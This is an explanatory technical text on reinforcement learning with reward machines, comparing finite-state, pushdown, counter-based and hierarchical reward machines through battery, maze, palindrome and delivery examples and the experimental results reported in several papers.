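Suppose a machine with 100 states could assign the rewards for this task correctly. The robot can charge for 0, 1, 2 or up to 100 steps. That makes 101 possibilities, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state. Say these are 40 and 70 steps. If the robot then makes 50 moves, the machine gives the same rewards in both cases, even though the robot runs out of charge only in the first. The argument works for any number of states, as long as the battery has no maximum charge.

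*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the labels with conditions on the environment's state. These machines are easier to write, but they still have finitely many states and so have the same limit on memory.

### A stack that holds the charge

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. At each step it reads an input and the symbol on top of the stack, moves to a new state, and replaces the top symbol with a possibly empty string of symbols. Some transitions need no input. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the condition for a deterministic automaton, which is that no transition that reads an input is available where one that needs no input is available.

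The battery needs only one kind of stack symbol. Charging pushes a symbol, moving pops one, and moving with none left leads to a failure state.

A state of the product consists of the robot's position, the automaton's state and the whole stack. This product is a recursive MDP, in which a push is a call and a pop is a return. The robot's position and the automaton's state may both change during a call, so a component needs a separate exit for each combination of the two.

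For example, suppose a corridor has squares 0 to 3, with the charger on square 0 and the target on square 3. The battery starts empty.

| Action | Square | Charge (stack height) | In the recursive MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | no pending calls |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | call |
| Charge | 0 | 2 | call |
| Charge | 0 | 3 | call |
| Move | 1 | 2 | return through the exit for square 1 |
| Move | 2 | 1 | return through the exit for square 2 |
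| Move | 3 | 0 | return through the exit for square 3, target reached |

If the robot had charged only twice, the stack would be empty on square 2 and the next move would fail.

A specification is context-free if a pushdown automaton can check it. Hahn and colleagues state that recursive MDPs can capture every context-free specification on a finite MDP. But their convergence theorem for random models does not cover the resulting recursive MDPs, because it requires a single exit. The model also has to be proper, meaning that its runs eventually end. A robot that charges forever never finishes, so the designer has to add a small probability of ending the run.

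### Palindromes on a small grid

Hahn and colleagues tested a context-free task on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts on a random square and must reach the centre by a sequence of moves that forms an even-length palindrome. Without walls, this would be impossible from any outer square. An even-length palindrome contains each move an even number of times, so it shifts the agent by an even number of squares both vertically and horizontally, but the centre is one row away, one column away, or both.

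The agent therefore has to use the walls, because a move against a wall leaves it in place. From the middle of the left edge, "west, east, east, west" works. The agent stays in place on the first move, reaches the centre on the second, reaches the right edge on the third and returns to the centre on the fourth.

To check a palindrome, a pushdown automaton pushes the moves of the first half, then pops one for each matching move of the second half. It has to be nondeterministic because the moves read so far don't determine where the middle is. For example, "west, east, east, west" may be a complete palindrome or the first four moves of a longer one. Hahn and colleagues give the agent a special action for choosing the middle, much as a learner chooses when a limit-deterministic automaton jumps. The agent uses the same action to declare the sequence finished.

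The agent receives 50 for success, −5 for an action that makes the automaton reject, and −1 for every other step. To make the model proper, the environment turns each chosen action into the special action with probability 0.01. This ruins about 4 per cent of runs from the left edge, even under the best policy.

The experiment compared two neural learners with matched settings and ten training runs each. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural version of Q-learning, treated calls and returns as ordinary transitions. A neural version of recursive Q-learning also received the list of exit values. The recursive learner converged to an optimal policy, while DQN failed to find a good one.

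DQN apparently had no memory of earlier moves, which makes this task very hard. The first push against the wall leaves the agent on the same square, so a policy whose only input is the square cannot distinguish the situations before and after that move. From this square, adding the top of the stack as an input would be enough, and this is a much simpler memory than exit values. The policy can then move west when the stack is empty, move east when "west" is on top, and use the special action when "east" is on top. In the second half, it repeats whichever move is on top, then declares the sequence finished when the stack is empty.

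### How much of the stack a policy needs to see

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* adds a stack to reward machines, so that transitions and rewards also depend on the top stack symbol. A pushdown reward machine must be deterministic, so it can check palindromes only if something marks the middle.

In the paper's main example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return along the same route. On the way out, the machine pushes the direction of each move onto a stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the direction on top of the stack, which the machine then pops. The agent gets a reward of −1 for a wrong move and 1 for arriving back at the start.

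The paper compares policies given the whole stack with policies given only its top k symbols. In the maze, the top symbol is enough to find the way back.

Other tasks require the agent to see more than the top of the stack. In an experiment from the paper's earlier version, the stack holds between one and five paint stains, and a request for i units of soap costs i/(i + 1). With five stains, one request for five units costs 0.83, while five requests for one unit cost 2.5. An agent that sees only the top symbol cannot count the stains, so it has to request soap repeatedly or risk requesting too much. Among five agents that saw between one and five symbols, those that saw more earned more reward, and only the one that saw all five was optimal.

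The battery example falls in between if moves are unreliable. Suppose each move fails with probability 0.1, and a failed move uses a unit of charge but leaves the robot in place. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1, and each charging step gives a reward of −0.01.

| Charge on leaving | Probability of reaching the target | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.699 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
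| 5 | 0.991 | 0.941 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.939 |

The robot should leave with five units. A policy that sees the top five symbols can do this by charging until it sees five units. One that sees only the top four cannot tell four units from five, so if it always makes the same choice in the same situation, it leaves with at most four or charges forever.

The paper gives a condition under which the best policy that sees only the top k stack symbols does as well as the best policy overall. For each position and machine state, all stacks with the same top k symbols must have the same optimal value and the same best actions. The proof requires only a shared best action, so the values can differ. In the maze, a longer way back has a lower discounted value, but the best next step is the same.

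The condition is difficult to check. There are infinitely many stacks to compare, so the paper suggests limiting the stack to the greatest height possible in an episode. With four directions and 20 moves, this still leaves about 1.5 trillion stacks. The check also requires first solving the problem for the whole stack, which the shorter view is meant to avoid. For a task like the maze, it is easier to argue directly from the rules.

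The experiments show how much a smaller table can help. All the agents in this table used plain Q-learning:

| Task | Agent sees the top symbol | Agent sees the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 5 × 5 | learned | learned |
| Maze, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 | learned | not learned |
| Several treasures, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 | learned | not learned |
| Eight deliveries, 20 × 20 | learned | not learned |

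With enough training, the whole-stack agents should do at least as well, but their tables were probably too large to fill in the time available. Counterfactual updates can speed up learning. After each real step, the learner also updates its table as if the machine had been in each of its other states, with each stack seen so far. These updates enabled a whole-stack agent to learn the eight deliveries, but in the two larger mazes there were so many stacks that the updates used up the time limit.

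The paper also tested a continuous task in which the agent first touches eight numbered balls. Then, for each number in reverse order, it touches one of two other balls if the number was even and the other if it was odd. An agent that saw the top symbol learned this on both maps. An agent that used a recurrent network for memory instead of the machine improved on the smaller map but failed on the larger one. The comparison is uneven because the top symbol identifies the next ball, while the recurrent network has to learn what to remember.

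Counters are an alternative to a stack. A machine from *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) with two or more counters can carry out any computation, so it can express more tasks than a machine with one stack. But it has to store a route as a number, with each move as a digit in base 4. A route of 20 moves can require a number of about a trillion, which the machine builds by repeatedly adding constants. With plain Q-learning, an agent using counters learned only the 5 × 5 maze. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables to reward machines, so they can also express tasks that involve counting.

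### Reward machines that call one another

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one reward machine call another. For example, the machine for making a book calls the machines for paper and leather. No machine may call itself, even indirectly, so each appears on the call stack at most once, which limits the stack's depth.

Every such hierarchy has an equivalent single reward machine, but that machine can be exponentially larger. A hierarchy can therefore save space, but it doesn't expand the set of tasks that can be expressed. It can't express the battery task or the maze task, because both need unlimited depth.

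Smaller machines are easier to learn, however. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues infer them from examples of successful, failed and unfinished runs, starting with the simplest tasks. For one task with two levels, their method learned the hierarchy in 1.5 seconds and the equivalent single machine in 3.2 seconds. Three other methods for single machines took between 17 and 348 seconds. Skills from simpler tasks also help the agent explore. In a grid with four rooms and lava, an agent without these skills needed 128 times as many episodes to collect examples for the same task. The paper on pushdown reward machines leaves learning the machine to future work.

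### When a finite machine is enough

Real batteries have a maximum charge and real episodes end, so one could object that a finite machine is always enough. This is true in principle. If the stack never holds more than n symbols, a finite machine can use one state for each possible stack. How many states this takes depends on the number of different symbols:

| Greatest stack height | Battery (one symbol) | Route (four directions) |
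|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 11 | about 1.4 million |
| 20 | 21 | about 1.5 trillion |
| 100 | 101 | about 2 × 10⁶⁰ |

For the battery, the finite machine is usually the better choice. It needs 101 states for 100 units, plus one for failure, and all the theory for finite-state machines applies. Large counts can also be rare. In a task from *Counting Reward Automata*, the agent visits a square marked A until the mark changes to B, which happens with probability 0.5 after each visit. It must then visit another square as many times as it visited A. A machine that counts only to 10 is too small for about one episode in a thousand.

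For routes, the finite machine quickly becomes too large to build. If every sequence of moves is possible, a cleverer design does not help, because each route requires a different way back and so must leave the machine in a different state.

The pushdown machine for the maze has only four states, but a policy that depends on the whole stack still needs a table entry for each stack, just as it would with the finite machine. Limiting the policy's view of the stack or using exit values makes the table smaller, because many stacks can then share an entry.

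Seeing only the top one or two symbols also helps the agent generalise. In a second version of the delivery task, agents trained on four deliveries and were tested on eight. Those with this limited view learned to complete all eight if they used counterfactual updates or a hierarchical method. A longer list of deliveries has the same top symbols, so the agent has already seen them in training. With a finite machine for eight deliveries, the agent would start the test in machine states it had never visited during training.

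The disadvantage is that less can be decided about the task. With a finite machine, the product is a finite MDP, and an algorithm can compute the best expected reward exactly. With a pushdown machine, the product generally has several exits, and the undecidability theorem for recursive MDPs carries over, because a finite MDP can supply just the actions and the random draws while the pushdown machine imitates the calls and returns of any recursive MDP. (The battery is easier to analyse because its stack is only a counter.)

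A time limit makes the question decidable again, but an exact answer may require examining every possible stack. An engineer could train a policy with a limited view and check it exactly at small depths. In a maze with 25 squares, checking routes of up to five moves would involve fewer than 70,000 combinations of square, stack and direction of travel, but it would not cover longer routes.

### A network that learns what to remember

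Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, use two networks instead of giving the learner a machine. One is trained to predict, from the run so far, the probability that the run will later satisfy the specification. The other chooses the actions, using the first network's internal features as its memory.

The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with two errands, a and b. The agent earns a reward of n if it completes errand a n times and then errand b the same number of times. The average reward was 7.37. Four of the five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth stayed at 1. An earlier method that used a finite automaton with counts up to 15 reached only 2.

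The automaton has 137 states, one for each possible pair of counts plus a failure state. That is small for a computer, although Brozovich and colleagues present it as a sign that finite machines grow too fast. Each errand takes at least 18 moves and an episode lasts 400 steps, so no agent could get beyond n = 11. The limit of 15 therefore did not restrict the earlier method.

The learned memory explains only part of the improvement. The new method also gives extra weight to runs with high rewards, and when Brozovich and colleagues reduced this weight, the method reached only n = 1. Two standard methods that used the same type of network without the predictor also stayed at about n = 1.

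The paper proves that the predictor's features can replace the automaton state if the prediction error is at most ε and, for each position of the agent, any two automaton states have success probabilities more than 4ε apart. This is a strong assumption. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at most 25 automaton states can meet it when ε = 0.01. For 137 states, ε would have to be below about 0.0018, and if the counts have no limit, no positive ε is small enough.
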